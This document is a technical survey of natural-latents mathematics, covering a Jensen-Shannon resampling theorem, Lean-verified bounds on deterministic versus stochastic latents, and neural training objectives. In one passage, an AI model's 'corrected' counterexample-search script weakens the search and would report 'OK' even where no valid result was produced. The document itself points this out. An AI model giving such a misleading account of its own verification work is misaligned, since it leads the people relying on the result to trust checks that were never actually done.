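Bounding the errors of the resampled latent itself requires moving between distributions regardless of which one the expectation is taken over. KL divergence doesn't allow this because it isn't symmetric. It also violates the triangle inequality, so the divergence from P to R can be arbitrarily large even when the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R are both small.

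On 31 October 2025 Lorell, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the claim by replacing KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(U||V) = ½ D(U||M) + ½ D(V||M), where M = (U + V)/2

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between the distributions U and V, then draws a sample from the chosen one. JS(U||V) is the information the sample gives about the coin, so it is at most one bit. Its square root is a metric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

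Let JX and JY be the Jensen–Shannon versions of the redundancy errors for X and Y, and JM that of the mediation error. If we redraw the latent from Y, the new errors satisfy

JY′ = 0

JX′ ≤ (2√JY + √JX)²

JM′ ≤ (2√JY + √JM)²

A simpler but looser consequence is that each new error is at most five times the sum of the original three. The theorem covers mediation as well as redundancy, while the August post's attempted proof covered only redundancy.

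The proof of the second line follows the same three steps as before. Using the square root of JS as the distance, Q to P is √JY, P to S is √JX, and S to R is at most √JY by the averaging argument. For mediation, the path goes from Q to P, then to the mediated version of P, and then to the mediated version of Q, where the last distance is again at most √JY. If JX and JY are equal, the bound on JX′ is nine times either of them, the same factor as in the original claim. The proof doesn't use a small-error approximation, so it has nothing corresponding to the faulty step.

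In the machine example, the original Jensen–Shannon error for Y is about 0.31s bits, and the new one for X is about 0.56s bits. The ratio stays at about 1.8 as s shrinks, because Jensen–Shannon divergence limits how much even the most surprising outcome can add to the error.

That cap is also the main drawback. If X in the random string example is instead blank 99 percent of the time, redrawing the copy latent from Y gives a KL redundancy error of about 0.01 bits per bit of the string, or about 10 bits for a 1000-bit string. The Jensen–Shannon error stays below 0.01 bits at any length. A small Jensen–Shannon error therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL error, which matters because the other results on natural latents, including the bound on translation between agents, use KL divergence and entropy.

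One commenter defended KL divergence because it measures how much worse we predict or compress the world when we use the wrong distribution, and avoiding that loss is presumably what leads different minds to adopt the same abstractions. On this view, its asymmetry is deliberate, since one distribution is the truth and the other is a model of it. Lorell was undecided about switching, said the Jensen–Shannon divergence looked somewhat ad hoc, and wanted a better reason for choosing one measure of error over another.

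### The search for a counterexample to the new theorem

After the August experience, readers wanted numerical checks. Lorell tested the bounds on three binary variables, using random tables and a simple gradient search for violations, and the bounds held in every check.

A commenter also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a search, but did not read the code. The first script checked four example tables, and the second used PyTorch, a library that computes gradients. The second script represented the joint distribution of X, Y and Λ as a softmax of random numbers, then adjusted those numbers with Adam to maximize the amount by which each error exceeded its bound. It ran 2000 steps from each of three random starts for each part of the theorem. The planned tables had three to five values for each observable and two or three for the latent.

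The first run began with the error that resampling makes exactly zero, and computed values for it between −1.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. A Jensen–Shannon divergence can't be negative, so these values show the level of rounding noise. On the bound for the other redundancy error, all three starts had produced undefined values by step 200, and the program then crashed before reaching the mediation bound or the larger tables. The undefined values probably came from the square roots of errors in the bound. The search pushes those errors toward zero, and rounding can then make one slightly negative.

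The model's corrected script ran on smaller tables, and the commenter reported no counterexample, but most of the corrections weakened the search. The script raised every probability to at least 10⁻¹⁰, started close to the uniform distribution, and replaced Adam with gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01. The effective rate with momentum is about 0.1, so the script would have difficulty pushing any probability much below 0.01 in 1500 steps. It counted only violations above 10⁻⁶, and its summary would have marked a part of the theorem as "OK" even if the search for that part had produced no valid number.

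As a useful control, the commenter had the model test the false August theorem in the same way, once in the same conversation and once in a new one. The model reported counterexamples both times, and in the new conversation it found them during gradient descent. This suggests that such a search can sometimes detect a false bound, but the evidence is weak because apparent violations can come from rounding and nobody reported checking these at higher precision. The Jensen–Shannon theorem is secure because its proof is short enough to check by hand.

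## What a small error guarantees

If an optimizer returns a stochastic latent with total error ε for two finite observables X and Y, then some function of X and Y has a total deterministic error of at most 7ε. This matters because the guarantee about translation between agents requires a deterministic latent.

If ε is 0.01 bits, someone who sees only X has at most 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the value of that function. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as having small conditional entropy, and leaves open whether one could then usually guess the value. One could, because the probability that the most likely value is wrong is at most half the entropy in bits, which here is at most 3.5 percent.

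### The bounty and the 2025 proof

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one with comparable errors, and said that errors two or three times as large would be fine. A companion bounty in May, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, required bounds to hold for errors of every size, so an approximation valid only for small errors would not count.

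Four months later they closed the first bounty with a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. A reader's example helps to explain it. Suppose the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror is fogged and whether someone has goose pimples, and either sign tells nearly as much about the temperature as both together. The proof then goes as follows:

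- Redraw the temperature from the state of the mirror alone, which makes one redundancy condition exact.
- Replace this latent with a Pareto-optimal one that is at least as good on all three errors.
- Merge any labels that give the same distribution over the state of the mirror.

Wentworth expected this to leave two groups of temperatures, one where the mirror fogs and one where it doesn't. As the reader noted, the example only works if goose pimples appear at roughly the same temperatures as the fog.

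The proof failed because redrawing a latent from one observable can multiply its redundancy error without limit. When Gillen and Harwood discovered this, Wentworth and Lorell had already written *Natural Latents* around deterministic latents, believing that they lost no generality by doing so. Wentworth and Lorell had to add a note withdrawing that claim.

In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. Their searches had found no counterexample, and the conjecture held in the exact case and seemed to hold for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They had no good leads on a proof, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one in the next year or two.

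### Lorell's theorem

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. He had spent about a month trying different ways of getting language models to formalize and prove the result. The theorem says that there is a constant C with the following property. For every joint distribution of two finite observables, there is a function f such that Γ = f(X,Y) satisfies

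I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) ]

for every latent Λ. The same C works however many values X and Y can take. The function f depends only on the joint distribution, so one deterministic latent satisfies the inequality for all stochastic latents at once. The smallest valid C is therefore the largest possible ratio between the best deterministic and the best stochastic total error, which is the ratio that Harwood and Gillen were measuring.

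Lean checks the proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Another researcher had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's proof appeared, and a short argument showed that the proof covers that version too.

Lorell's first value for C was 1771. Others, also working with language models, lowered it to 698, then 517, then 96. Alexis Olson then rewrote the whole proof, incorporating work by several of them, and brought C below 7. All these upper bounds have Lean proofs.

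Proofs have also raised the lower limit on C, first to 1.948 and later to just above 2. Lorell's tests had given 1.838, which he took to be close to the true constant. The last proof is a computer calculation with exact fractions and guaranteed error intervals, for a distribution on a circle of 30 points. A separate Lean proof shows that a factor of two is enough for binary observables. So any table that needs a factor above two must be larger than 2×2, which helps explain why experiments with small tables underestimated the constant.

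Another Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. It first applied only to weak redundancy, but now also covers strong redundancy and everything in between. The Lean files are in public repositories. The stoch_to_det repository has Lorell's original proof, natural-latents has the bound below 7, and general_stoch_to_det has the extension to more observables.

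### Totals and largest errors

The bounty was for a slightly different result, a bound on each error separately. If all three stochastic errors are at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, and the theorem gives a deterministic latent whose errors are each at most 21ε. This factor of 21 is much larger than the intended factor of two or three.

An example that one reader proposed in 2025 shows that some of the gap is unavoidable. Let Λ be a fair bit, and let X and Y each copy it with a mistake one time in ten. The mistakes tend to coincide, so X and Y differ about 10 percent of the time. As a latent, Λ has a mediation error of 0.089 bits and two redundancy errors of 0.091 bits each.

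The copy latent's only error is 0.47 bits, more than five times Λ's largest error. Its total error is only 1.7 times Λ's, because Λ's total adds up three errors of similar size. A latent that records whether X and Y are both 1 has a redundancy error of 0.236 bits on each side. No deterministic latent for this table has a lower largest error, so the constant for largest errors must be at least 2.6.

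### When the bound says something new

A constant or copy latent is always available, with a total error of min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]. The theorem adds to this only if Cε is smaller. For two fair bits that differ with probability 0.11, the constant and copy latents both have errors of 0.50 bits, so ε has to be below 0.50/C:

| Value of C | The theorem improves on 0.50 bits only if ε is below |
|---|---|
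| 1771 | 0.0003 bits |
| 698 | 0.0007 bits |
| 96 | 0.005 bits |
| 7 | 0.07 bits |
| 2 (binary observables only) | 0.25 bits |

The best stochastic latent for these bits has an error of 0.275 bits, so none of these constants gives any new information about them. The same is true of fair bits with any other correlation, because their ratio never exceeds 1.818 and even a factor of two would not improve on the constant and copy latents.

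Flips of a coin of unknown bias are closer to the cases natural latents were designed for. Suppose that X and Y are batches of 1000 flips and that the bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. As a latent, the bias has a total error of about one bit, half a bit for each redundancy condition. With C = 7, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 7 bits. But the two batches share only about 3.9 bits of information, so the constant latent does better than this bound. Even Carol's median has a total error of about 3.0 bits.

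Longer batches share more information, and the theorem starts to guarantee something new at about 75,000 flips per batch. With C = 96, this would have required about 10⁵⁸ flips per batch.

The improvement in C from 96 to 7 matters for the noisy strings described earlier, in which k bits are nearly shared and k pairs of private bits are nearly independent. The constant and copy latents have errors of about 0.989k bits or more. Suppose an optimizer finds a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.0117k bits. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1.12k bits, which doesn't show that any deterministic latent beats those two. With C = 7, the limit is 0.082k bits, so some deterministic latent must have an error no more than a twelfth of theirs.

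The theorem can also be used in reverse to get a lower bound on the stochastic error, which gradient search can't provide. For example, if enumeration shows that the best deterministic latent for a 3×3 table has a total error of 0.7 bits, then no stochastic latent for that table can have a total error below 0.1 bits.

### Getting from the stochastic latent to the deterministic one

The theorem guarantees that a good function f exists but does not identify it. Lorell's proof is not constructive, and he listed a constructive one among the things he most wanted. The 2025 proof also gave no method for finding the Pareto-optimal latent. Wentworth suggested starting from the redrawn latent and improving it until no error could be reduced without increasing another.

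The optimizer's latent does provide a strong clue. Adapting the lemma behind the translation theorem to a stochastic mediator gives

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)

The first term on the right is at most ε and the other two together are at most 7ε, so knowing Λ leaves at most 8ε bits of uncertainty about Γ. If ε is small, each value of Λ nearly always occurs with a single value of Γ, although several values of Λ may occur with the same value of Γ.

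The groupings of Λ's labels are therefore a natural place to look for Γ. For each grouping, we assign every cell of the table to its most likely group and compute the errors of the resulting function. Four labels have only 15 groupings, far fewer than the cells of even a small table have. For the fair bits that differ with probability 0.11, keeping the two labels separate and breaking ties in favor of X gives the copy latent, and merging them gives the constant latent. These are the two best deterministic latents for that table.

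Rounding in this way may not always find a function that meets the bound. But if the best function found has more than seven times the error of the stochastic latent, a better function must exist.

Two deterministic natural latents nearly determine each other, so it makes little difference which low-error function a search finds. If two functions each have a total error of at most 7ε, then someone who knows the value of one has at most 14ε bits of uncertainty about the value of the other.

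### Why the theorem is about a sum

The theorem bounds only the total error, so Γ's error may be divided differently between mediation and redundancy than Λ's. For example, a stochastic latent might have only redundancy errors, while the best deterministic latent is a constant, which has only mediation error. To rule this out, one of the people working on the bound's constant factor hoped to show that some deterministic latent has no more mediation error than Λ and redundancy errors at most a constant factor larger.

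The AI model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X and Y be fair bits that differ with probability e. To produce the latent V, toss a biased coin that is independent of both bits. With probability p, V reveals X, and otherwise it is blank. Its errors are

I(X;Y|V) = (1 − p) I(X;Y)

I(V;X|Y) = p h(e)

I(V;Y|X) = 0

The constant latent has a mediation error of I(X;Y), which is more than V's, so it doesn't qualify. By the earlier ring argument, every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least h(e). The deterministic redundancy error is therefore at least 1/p times the stochastic one, so the ratio between them grows without limit as p approaches 0.

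For e = 0.11 and p = 0.01, V has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. Every deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as V has a redundancy error of at least 0.50 bits, a hundred times V's. But the constant latent's mediation error is only 0.005 bits higher than V's.

Allowing the deterministic latent slightly more mediation error than V is enough to rule out this counterexample. If it may have η bits more than V, the ratio for these bits can't exceed I(X;Y)/η. If it may have twice V's mediation error, the ratio can't exceed two. A weaker conjecture that allows such extra error may still be true.

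### Time-sharing

V is an example of time-sharing, which means using one scheme part of the time and another the rest. A coin flip determines whether V uses the copy latent or the constant latent, and V's value reveals which, since a blank appears only when the constant is used. Each of V's errors is therefore the average of the two latents' corresponding errors, weighted by how often each latent is used.

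Any two latents can be time-shared in this way, so the region of tension is convex, as *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* (2014) also describes it. Deterministic latents give only a finite set of points in this region. Two fair bits have 15 deterministic latents. For e below 1/2, each of them except the constant and the two copies is worse than one of those three, so deterministic latents give no useful points between the constant and the copies.

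The deterministic latent lacks a coin that both observables reveal. Suppose we add the same fair coin toss to X and to Y. A function can now record the toss and copy the original bit of X only if the toss came up heads. This function has half the mediation error of the constant latent and half the redundancy error of the copy latent. Large systems don't need the coin. Given a hundred independent pairs of bits, a function can copy X from one pair and ignore the other 99 pairs. Its average errors per pair are the same as V's with p = 0.01.

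Time-sharing also exposes a second gap in the 2025 proof. V satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, so the rest of the proof should have turned it into a deterministic latent that was no worse on any of the three errors. No such latent exists. (The proof assumed that every probability was positive, but adding a little noise to V satisfies this assumption without changing the conclusion.)

The problem comes from replacing Pareto optimality with the minimum of a weighted sum. Every Pareto-optimal latent minimizes some weighted sum, but all the weight may be on the redundancy error that is already zero. The first-order conditions then hold automatically and don't justify merging labels. Repairing the resampling step alone would therefore not have fixed the proof.

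### Choosing weights

The theorem also implies a bound for searches that give mediation a weight of w and each redundancy error a weight of one. Changing the mediation weight from one to w changes the balance between the errors by a factor of at most max(w, 1/w), so the best deterministic weighted sum is at most C × max(w, 1/w) times the best stochastic one. Claude Opus 5 suggested that such weighted sums were the natural way to strengthen the theorem, since the time-sharing counterexample doesn't affect them.

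However, no single constant can work for every weight. Let X and Y be fair bits with a small correlation ρ. One exact mediator is a hidden fair bit that X and Y each copy with independent mistakes, at the rate that produces correlation ρ. It has no mediation error, and for small ρ its redundancy errors add up to about ρ nats. The best deterministic latent is either a constant latent, with a weighted error of w I(X;Y), or a copy of one of the bits, with an error of h(e), where e is the probability that X and Y differ. If w is large enough, the copy has the smaller error, which is still nearly one bit.

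For bits that differ 45 percent of the time, ρ is 0.1. The hidden bit has a total error of 0.132 bits, and the copy latent has an error of 0.993 bits. Once w reaches about 137, the best deterministic latent is at least 7.5 times worse than the best stochastic one. For bits that differ 49.5 percent of the time, this ratio reaches about 70 when w is near 14,000. In general, the constant must grow at least as fast as the square root of w.

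The weights therefore matter more for deterministic latents than for stochastic ones. As w rises, a stochastic search can move through latents with less and less mediation error. For two fair bits that differ with probability e, the best deterministic latent jumps from the constant to a copy of one bit when w passes h(e)/I(X;Y), which is 2.6 for e = 0.2, and no weight makes an intermediate latent optimal. The difference arises because the stochastic region is convex. Each point on the boundary of a convex region has a plane that touches the region there, and each plane corresponds to a choice of weights. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) also uses convexity to separate the region from the origin.

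Someone who needs a deterministic latent with a particular mediation error should therefore compare the deterministic candidates directly. Tuning w until a stochastic latent reaches that error doesn't guarantee that a similar deterministic latent exists.

### A stronger guarantee that fails

*$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* asked for a stronger result than the first bounty. It calls a variable a redund if it approximately satisfies both redundancy conditions, whether or not it mediates. It asked whether every pair of observables X and Y has a maximal redund, meaning a nearly deterministic redund that contains almost all the information about X and Y found in any other redund. A positive answer would have proved the first conjecture and made natural latents easier to compute.

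In the exact case, a maximal redund always exists. Consider a graph with a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line between two dots if those values can occur together. Any exact redund has the same distribution throughout a connected group of dots, so the group's label contains all the information that any redund has about X and Y. A little noise connects all the dots, which makes the label constant.

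A commenter's counterexample uses many independent pairs of fair bits. If the two bits in a pair rarely differ, a copy of either one is a redund with a small error. A maximal redund has to contain nearly all the information in every copy, so its error should grow with the number of pairs, even though each copy's error stays the same.

The maximal redund can't avoid this by leaving out a small part of each bit, though the commenter had not proved that. If each bit can take either value regardless of the other, a variable with zero redundancy error carries no information about the pair. A variable that contains nearly all of one bit therefore has at least a fixed positive amount of redundancy error for that pair, and these amounts add up across independent pairs. With enough pairs, the total exceeds any fixed multiple of the error allowed for a single redund.

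Lorell's theorem avoids this problem because it compares latents for the whole system, and the stochastic total also grows with the number of pairs. The commenter suggested a similar remedy for redunds, allowing more error in those that contain more shared information.

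## Objectives a neural network could train on

Every search described so far starts from the joint distribution, given as a table or a covariance matrix. For images and text, nobody can write that distribution down. A table for one grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, would need about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ entries. People have only samples, so a neural network, called the encoder, has to replace the adjustable table. It takes in x and y and returns a distribution P(λ|x,y).

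Training the encoder requires a loss computable from samples. The mediation and redundancy errors don't meet this requirement because they contain P(λ|x) and P(x|λ), and calculating these means averaging the encoder's output over an unknown data distribution.

### The sum of the mutual informations

Daniel C proposes a simpler target in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*. The idea is to fix the entropy H(Λ) and maximize

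S = I(X1;Λ) + ... + I(Xn;Λ)

Let "all" stand for the observables taken together, and TC for total correlation. The entropies of the separate observables add up to their joint entropy plus TC(all). Given Λ, the same is true with TC(all|Λ). Subtracting the second statement from the first gives

S = TC(all) − TC(all|Λ) + I(all;Λ)

TC(all|Λ) is the mediation error. If Λ is a function of the observables, I(all;Λ) equals H(Λ), so

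mediation error = TC(all) + H(Λ) − S

Each deterministic redundancy error is H(Λ|Xi) = H(Λ) − I(Xi;Λ), so

sum of redundancy errors = n H(Λ) − S

With H(Λ) fixed, increasing S by one bit reduces the mediation error and the sum of the redundancy errors by one bit each. There is then no tradeoff between the two conditions, so a search only has to maximize S.

Daniel C expects S to be easier to compute than the errors. This is plausible, because each term in S involves only one observable. A network that predicts Xi from Λ gives a lower bound on I(Xi;Λ), whereas the mediation error depends on how all the observables vary together given Λ. The post doesn't report an experiment.

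### Entropy as a dial

The latent's entropy sets the balance between mediation error and redundancy error. At zero entropy, the latent is constant and has only mediation error. With more entropy, the latent can hold information that reduces the mediation error, but eventually it also holds information that not every observable reveals, which adds redundancy error.

Daniel C considers two functions. The maximum redund has the most entropy of any function with no redundancy error, and the minimum mediator has the least entropy of any function with no mediation error. The conditions conflict only at entropies between these two, and an exact natural latent exists when the two entropies are equal. For the strings of 2k bits that share k of them, both entropies are k bits. For two fair bits that differ with probability 0.11, the maximum redund has zero entropy and the minimum mediator has one bit.

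The post also shows that if a minimal mediator exists, meaning one that every other mediator determines, then any minimum mediator is minimal. This condition is hard to meet, because by the translation theorem only a deterministic natural latent is a function of every mediator. For the fair bits, copies of X and of Y are both minimum mediators, but neither determines the other, so no minimal mediator exists.

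The dial works smoothly only if functions exist at every entropy. Five of the 15 functions of the two fair bits show the difficulty, with all figures in bits:

| What the latent records | Entropy | S | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Whether X = 0 and Y = 1 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Whether the bits differ | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Whether both bits are 0 | 0.99 | 1.48 | 0.01 |
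| The value of X | 1 | 1.50 | 0 |

If we cap the entropy at half a bit, the function with the largest S is the one that records whether X = 0 and Y = 1, and its mediation error is higher than the constant latent's. Daniel C's proof assumes that some function can reach the cap with the minimum mediation error, but no function can here. Large systems have many more functions to choose from. As with time-sharing, a function of many independent pairs can copy X from half of them. This takes half a bit of entropy per pair and leaves a mediation error of only 0.25 bits per pair.

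The shortage of functions also affects the post's suggested method for turning a stochastic latent Λ into a deterministic one, which is to look for the function with entropy I(all;Λ) that has the largest S. If this function matches Λ's mutual information with X, Y and the pair, then its mediation error equals Λ's, and its deterministic redundancy errors equal Λ's stochastic ones. (The post bounds the redundancy errors by twice the stochastic error, but the chain rule gives equality.) Such a function may not exist. For the fair bits, the best stochastic latent carries 0.635 bits about the pair. The function closest to that entropy records whether the bits differ and, if so, which one is 1. This function's total error is 1.89 bits, compared with 0.50 for a copy of X.

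### Noisy encoders

Exact entropy constraints are also hard to train on. The entropy of a function changes only when some input switches from one label to another, so a small change in the encoder's weights usually leaves it as it was, and the gradient is zero. The usual remedy is an encoder that returns a probability for each label, but that makes the latent noisy. The redundancy formula survives this change. The mediation formula doesn't, because

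TC(all) + H(Λ) − S = mediation error + H(Λ|all)

and the last term is no longer zero. At a fixed entropy, S can now rise because information replaces noise, even if the mediation error rises too. Let X and Y be independent coin tosses. A latent that records whether both came up heads has an entropy of 0.81 bits, an S of 0.62 bits and a mediation error of 0.19 bits. An unrelated event that also has probability 1/4 has the same entropy and an S of zero, yet its mediation error is zero.

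An encoder can also meet an entropy floor by adding noise to the latent. If X and Y are two records of one coin toss and the floor is three bits, every latent that meets the floor contains at least two bits of noise.

Fixing I(all;Λ) instead of H(Λ) removes the problem, since noise adds nothing to I(all;Λ). For every latent, noisy or not,

mediation error = TC(all) + I(all;Λ) − S

sum of stochastic redundancy errors = n I(all;Λ) − S

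where the redundancy errors are the strong ones. Daniel C's claim then holds for stochastic latents in general.

One can also replace the constraint with a price on information, which is easier to train on. If the mediation error has weight w and each redundancy error has weight one, minimizing the weighted sum is the same as maximizing

S − β I(all;Λ), with β = (w + n)/(w + 1)

The coefficient β is n when the objective includes only redundancy error, and it approaches 1 as mediation error dominates. The total error corresponds to β = (n + 1)/2, which is 3/2 for two observables.

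### Upper bounds from auxiliary networks

A loss that stands in for an error should be an upper bound on it. If it were a lower bound, training could reduce the loss while the error stayed large.

For redundancy, we add a second network r(λ|x) that sees only x and predicts the encoder's output. Inserting P(λ|x) into the log-ratio splits it in two:

E[ log P(λ|x,y) / r(λ|x) ] = I(Λ;Y|X) + E[ D(P(λ|x) || r(λ|x)) ]

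The left-hand side is the expected KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to r's. The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the redundancy error, and training r tightens that bound. *Learning multi-modal generative models with permutation-invariant encoders and tighter variational objectives* (2023) derives the same split for encoders that take any subset of the observables as input, so the split covers both weak and strong redundancy.

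The bound can be very loose if r is poor. For the best stochastic latent of the fair bits above, the true error is 0.1025 bits, but the bound is 0.635 bits when r is untrained and gives both labels probability 1/2.

For mediation, a standard method already provides most of the answer. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses data into a noisy code and reconstructs the data from the code. Its loss is the cost of the reconstruction plus the KL divergence from the encoder's output to a reference distribution p(λ), called the prior. If the code is Λ and separate decoders q(x|λ) and q(y|λ) reconstruct the two observables, then

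VAE loss = E[ −log q(x|λ) − log q(y|λ) ] + E[ log P(λ|x,y) / p(λ) ]

No decoder can have an expected cost below the conditional entropy, so the first average is at least H(X|Λ) + H(Y|Λ), which equals H(X,Y|Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ). The second average is at least I(X,Y;Λ). Adding these gives

VAE loss ≥ H(X,Y) + I(X;Y|Λ)

Because H(X,Y) depends only on the data, a VAE with separate decoders minimizes an upper bound on the mediation error plus a constant. With n observables and n decoders, the bound is on H(all) + TC(all|Λ). The decoders have to be separate because a single decoder that modeled x and y jointly could account for their dependence by itself, and the latent could then be constant.

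If the networks are flexible enough, every exact mediator achieves the minimum VAE loss, H(X,Y), including a complete copy of the data. The loss therefore does not favor a compact latent, and the redundancy terms are needed to distinguish among the mediators.

### The combined loss

For two observables, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pairs (x,y) from the data, and for each pair draw λ from the encoder's distribution P(λ|x,y).
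2. Compute the reconstruction cost −log q(x|λ) − log q(y|λ).
3. Compute the prior cost log P(λ|x,y)/p(λ).
4. Compute the redundancy costs log P(λ|x,y)/r1(λ|x) and log P(λ|x,y)/r2(λ|y).
5. Multiply the sum of steps 2 and 3 by the mediation weight, multiply each cost in step 4 by its own weight, and add everything up.
6. Average over the batch and adjust all the networks to lower the result.

With all weights equal to one, the expected loss is at least H(X,Y) plus the total error. All the networks are trained to minimize this loss, so training has no opposing objectives to balance. For the fair bits, H(X,Y) is 1.50 bits. With ideal auxiliary networks, the constant and copy latents both have a loss of 2.00 bits, and the best stochastic latent has a loss of 1.775 bits.

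In principle, the redundancy networks are unnecessary. *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction for Extracting Useful Representations of Large Empirical Multimodal Datasets* (2024) gives the loss of a multi-view autoencoder, which encodes three observables into one code and decodes each separately. Before approximation, this loss is I(all;Λ) minus a constant times S. Setting that constant to 1/β gives the weighted error again, up to scale and an added constant. A VAE with separate decoders and a weight of β = 3/2 on its prior term therefore has the total error of two observables as its target.

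The separate redundancy networks are still useful. In the shorter loss, for the same weight on the total error, inaccuracy in the decoders counts twice and inaccuracy in the prior counts n + 1 times. Image decoders are usually the least accurate of the networks, while r only has to predict a small code. The redundancy terms also bound the redundancy errors separately, and one can read these bounds during training.

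Both versions inherit the nonconvexity of the total error, so training can still settle on the constant latent when a better one exists.

An image decoder that predicts every pixel separately given λ in effect treats each pixel as an observable, which can lead the encoder to include information that a natural latent should leave out. Suppose X is a picture with a floor in one of ten equally likely colors, the floor covers a thousand pixels, and Y gives no information about the color. A natural latent for X and Y should leave the color out, but doing so adds about 3.3 bits to the decoder's loss at every floor pixel, or 3,300 bits in all. Including the color adds only about 3.3 bits to the prior term and 3.3 bits to the redundancy term, so the encoder includes it. To avoid this, each decoder must be able to model the dependence within its own observable.

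### What the unknown constant hides

H(X,Y) is constant, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't affect training. But without its value, the loss doesn't show how large the mediation error is. If the VAE part of the loss settles at 3,000 bits, the mediation error is at most 10 bits when H(X,Y) is 2,990 bits, but could be as high as 1,000 bits when H(X,Y) is 2,000 bits. Estimating H(X,Y) with another model of the data doesn't guarantee a valid bound, because a model's expected negative log-likelihood is never below the true entropy, and subtracting an overestimate makes the bound too small.

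The theorems need the error itself. Lorell's theorem starts from the total error of a stochastic latent, and the translation bound of Wentworth and Lorell needs the mediation error of Bob's latent. An inequality in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives the mediation error a practical meaning too. For any label T that the encoder does not see,

I(X;T|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(X;T|Y)

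If X and Y are photographs of the same animal and T is its species, either photograph may be enough to identify the species, in which case the last term is close to zero. The information X adds about the species once Λ is known is then at most about the mediation error. Using this guarantee requires knowing how large that error is.

The redundancy bounds contain no unknown constant and, leaving aside sampling error and memorization, they limit the actual redundancy errors. Alice could therefore check her side of the translation bound even if Bob could not check his. But her side requires deterministic redundancy, which a continuous latent does not have in any useful sense.

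### Continuous latents

For a continuous latent, the usual formula for H(Λ|X) gives a differential entropy, which depends on Λ's units. Halving every value of a one-dimensional latent lowers this entropy by one bit, although the latent carries as much information as before. An optimizer could keep lowering this "error" by shrinking Λ.

Rescaling Λ doesn't change the stochastic errors, but the encoder has to add some noise. Without noise, it puts all its probability on a single point, and the KL divergence from that distribution to any smooth r(λ|x) is infinite.

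Rounding Λ into bins gives it an ordinary discrete entropy. But once the bins are narrower than the uncertainty about Λ given X, halving their width adds about one bit per dimension to H(Λ|X), so a deterministic error is hard to interpret without knowing the bin width.

If the encoder has a finite set of labels, there are no bins to choose, and the average of −log r(λ|x) is an upper bound on H(Λ|X), again with no unknown constant. Replacing the log-ratio in step 4 with this average trains the encoder on deterministic redundancy. This brings back the many local minima of the deterministic loss, so it may work better to train on the stochastic errors first and then assign each input its most likely label.

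### Networks trained on similar losses

Machine learning researchers have trained networks on closely related losses for other purposes. *A tutorial on multi-view autoencoders using the multi-view-AE library* (2024) describes the Multi-View Total Correlation Autoencoder of Hwang and colleagues. Its encoder is trained to maximize TC(all) − TC(all|Λ), the reduction in the observables' total correlation when conditioning on Λ. This is the same as minimizing the mediation error.

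Their loss nevertheless contains KL terms from the joint encoder to an encoder for each single observable, which are the redundancy bounds above. The identity for S explains how they get in. If R is the sum of the strong redundancy errors, then

TC(all) − TC(all|Λ) = [ (n − 1) S − R ] / n

At these weights, the redundancy terms are just part of a rewritten form of the mediation error. Multiplying R by a constant c > 1 makes the objective equal to the mediation error plus (c − 1)/n times R, apart from a constant. Setting c to n + 1 gives the total error, which for two observables means tripling the original weight of the KL terms.

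In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022), Kleinman, Achille and colleagues come closest to a search for natural latents in images. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the maximum redund. To make this quantity trainable, they replace the two functions that compute the redund with noisy encoders, one for each view, and require the encoders to agree on every pair of views that can occur. In practice, they enforce this approximately by penalizing the KL divergence between the encoders.

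Giving each encoder only one view is simpler than using a joint encoder but more restrictive. If Λ comes from X alone, Y cannot improve a prediction of Λ from X, so one redundancy error is zero, and the KL divergence between the encoders is an upper bound on the other. The total error becomes I(X;Y) + I(X;Λ) − 2 I(Y;Λ), which is the information bottleneck objective with β = 2, plus a constant. For the fair bits that differ with probability 0.11, the minimum total error is about 0.42 bits, compared with 0.275 for a joint encoder.

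Kleinman and colleagues also give each view a private code, which the decoder uses together with the common one. The private codes can hold details such as the floor color, so the common code doesn't have to. The prior penalty is higher for the private codes than for the common code, because otherwise the network could put the shared information in the private codes.

The experiments used pairs of synthetic images. In pairs from 3dshapes, which contains pictures of simple objects in a room, the colors of the floor, wall and object differed between the two images, and the other factors were shared. In pairs from dSprites, which contains flat shapes, the horizontal and vertical positions differed. On both datasets, the common code captured the shared factors and the private codes captured the rest.

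When the private factors are independent of each other and of the shared ones, and each image reveals all of its own factors, the shared factors are an exact natural latent. The experiment therefore shows that a network can recover a natural latent from images when an exact one exists. The accompanying theorem assumes networks that can represent any function and sets the prior penalty on the common code to zero, whereas the training loss keeps it positive. The theorem also guarantees only that the shared factors are separated from the private ones as groups. It doesn't guarantee that individual factors, such as shape and size, are separated from each other, and natural latents have the same ambiguity.

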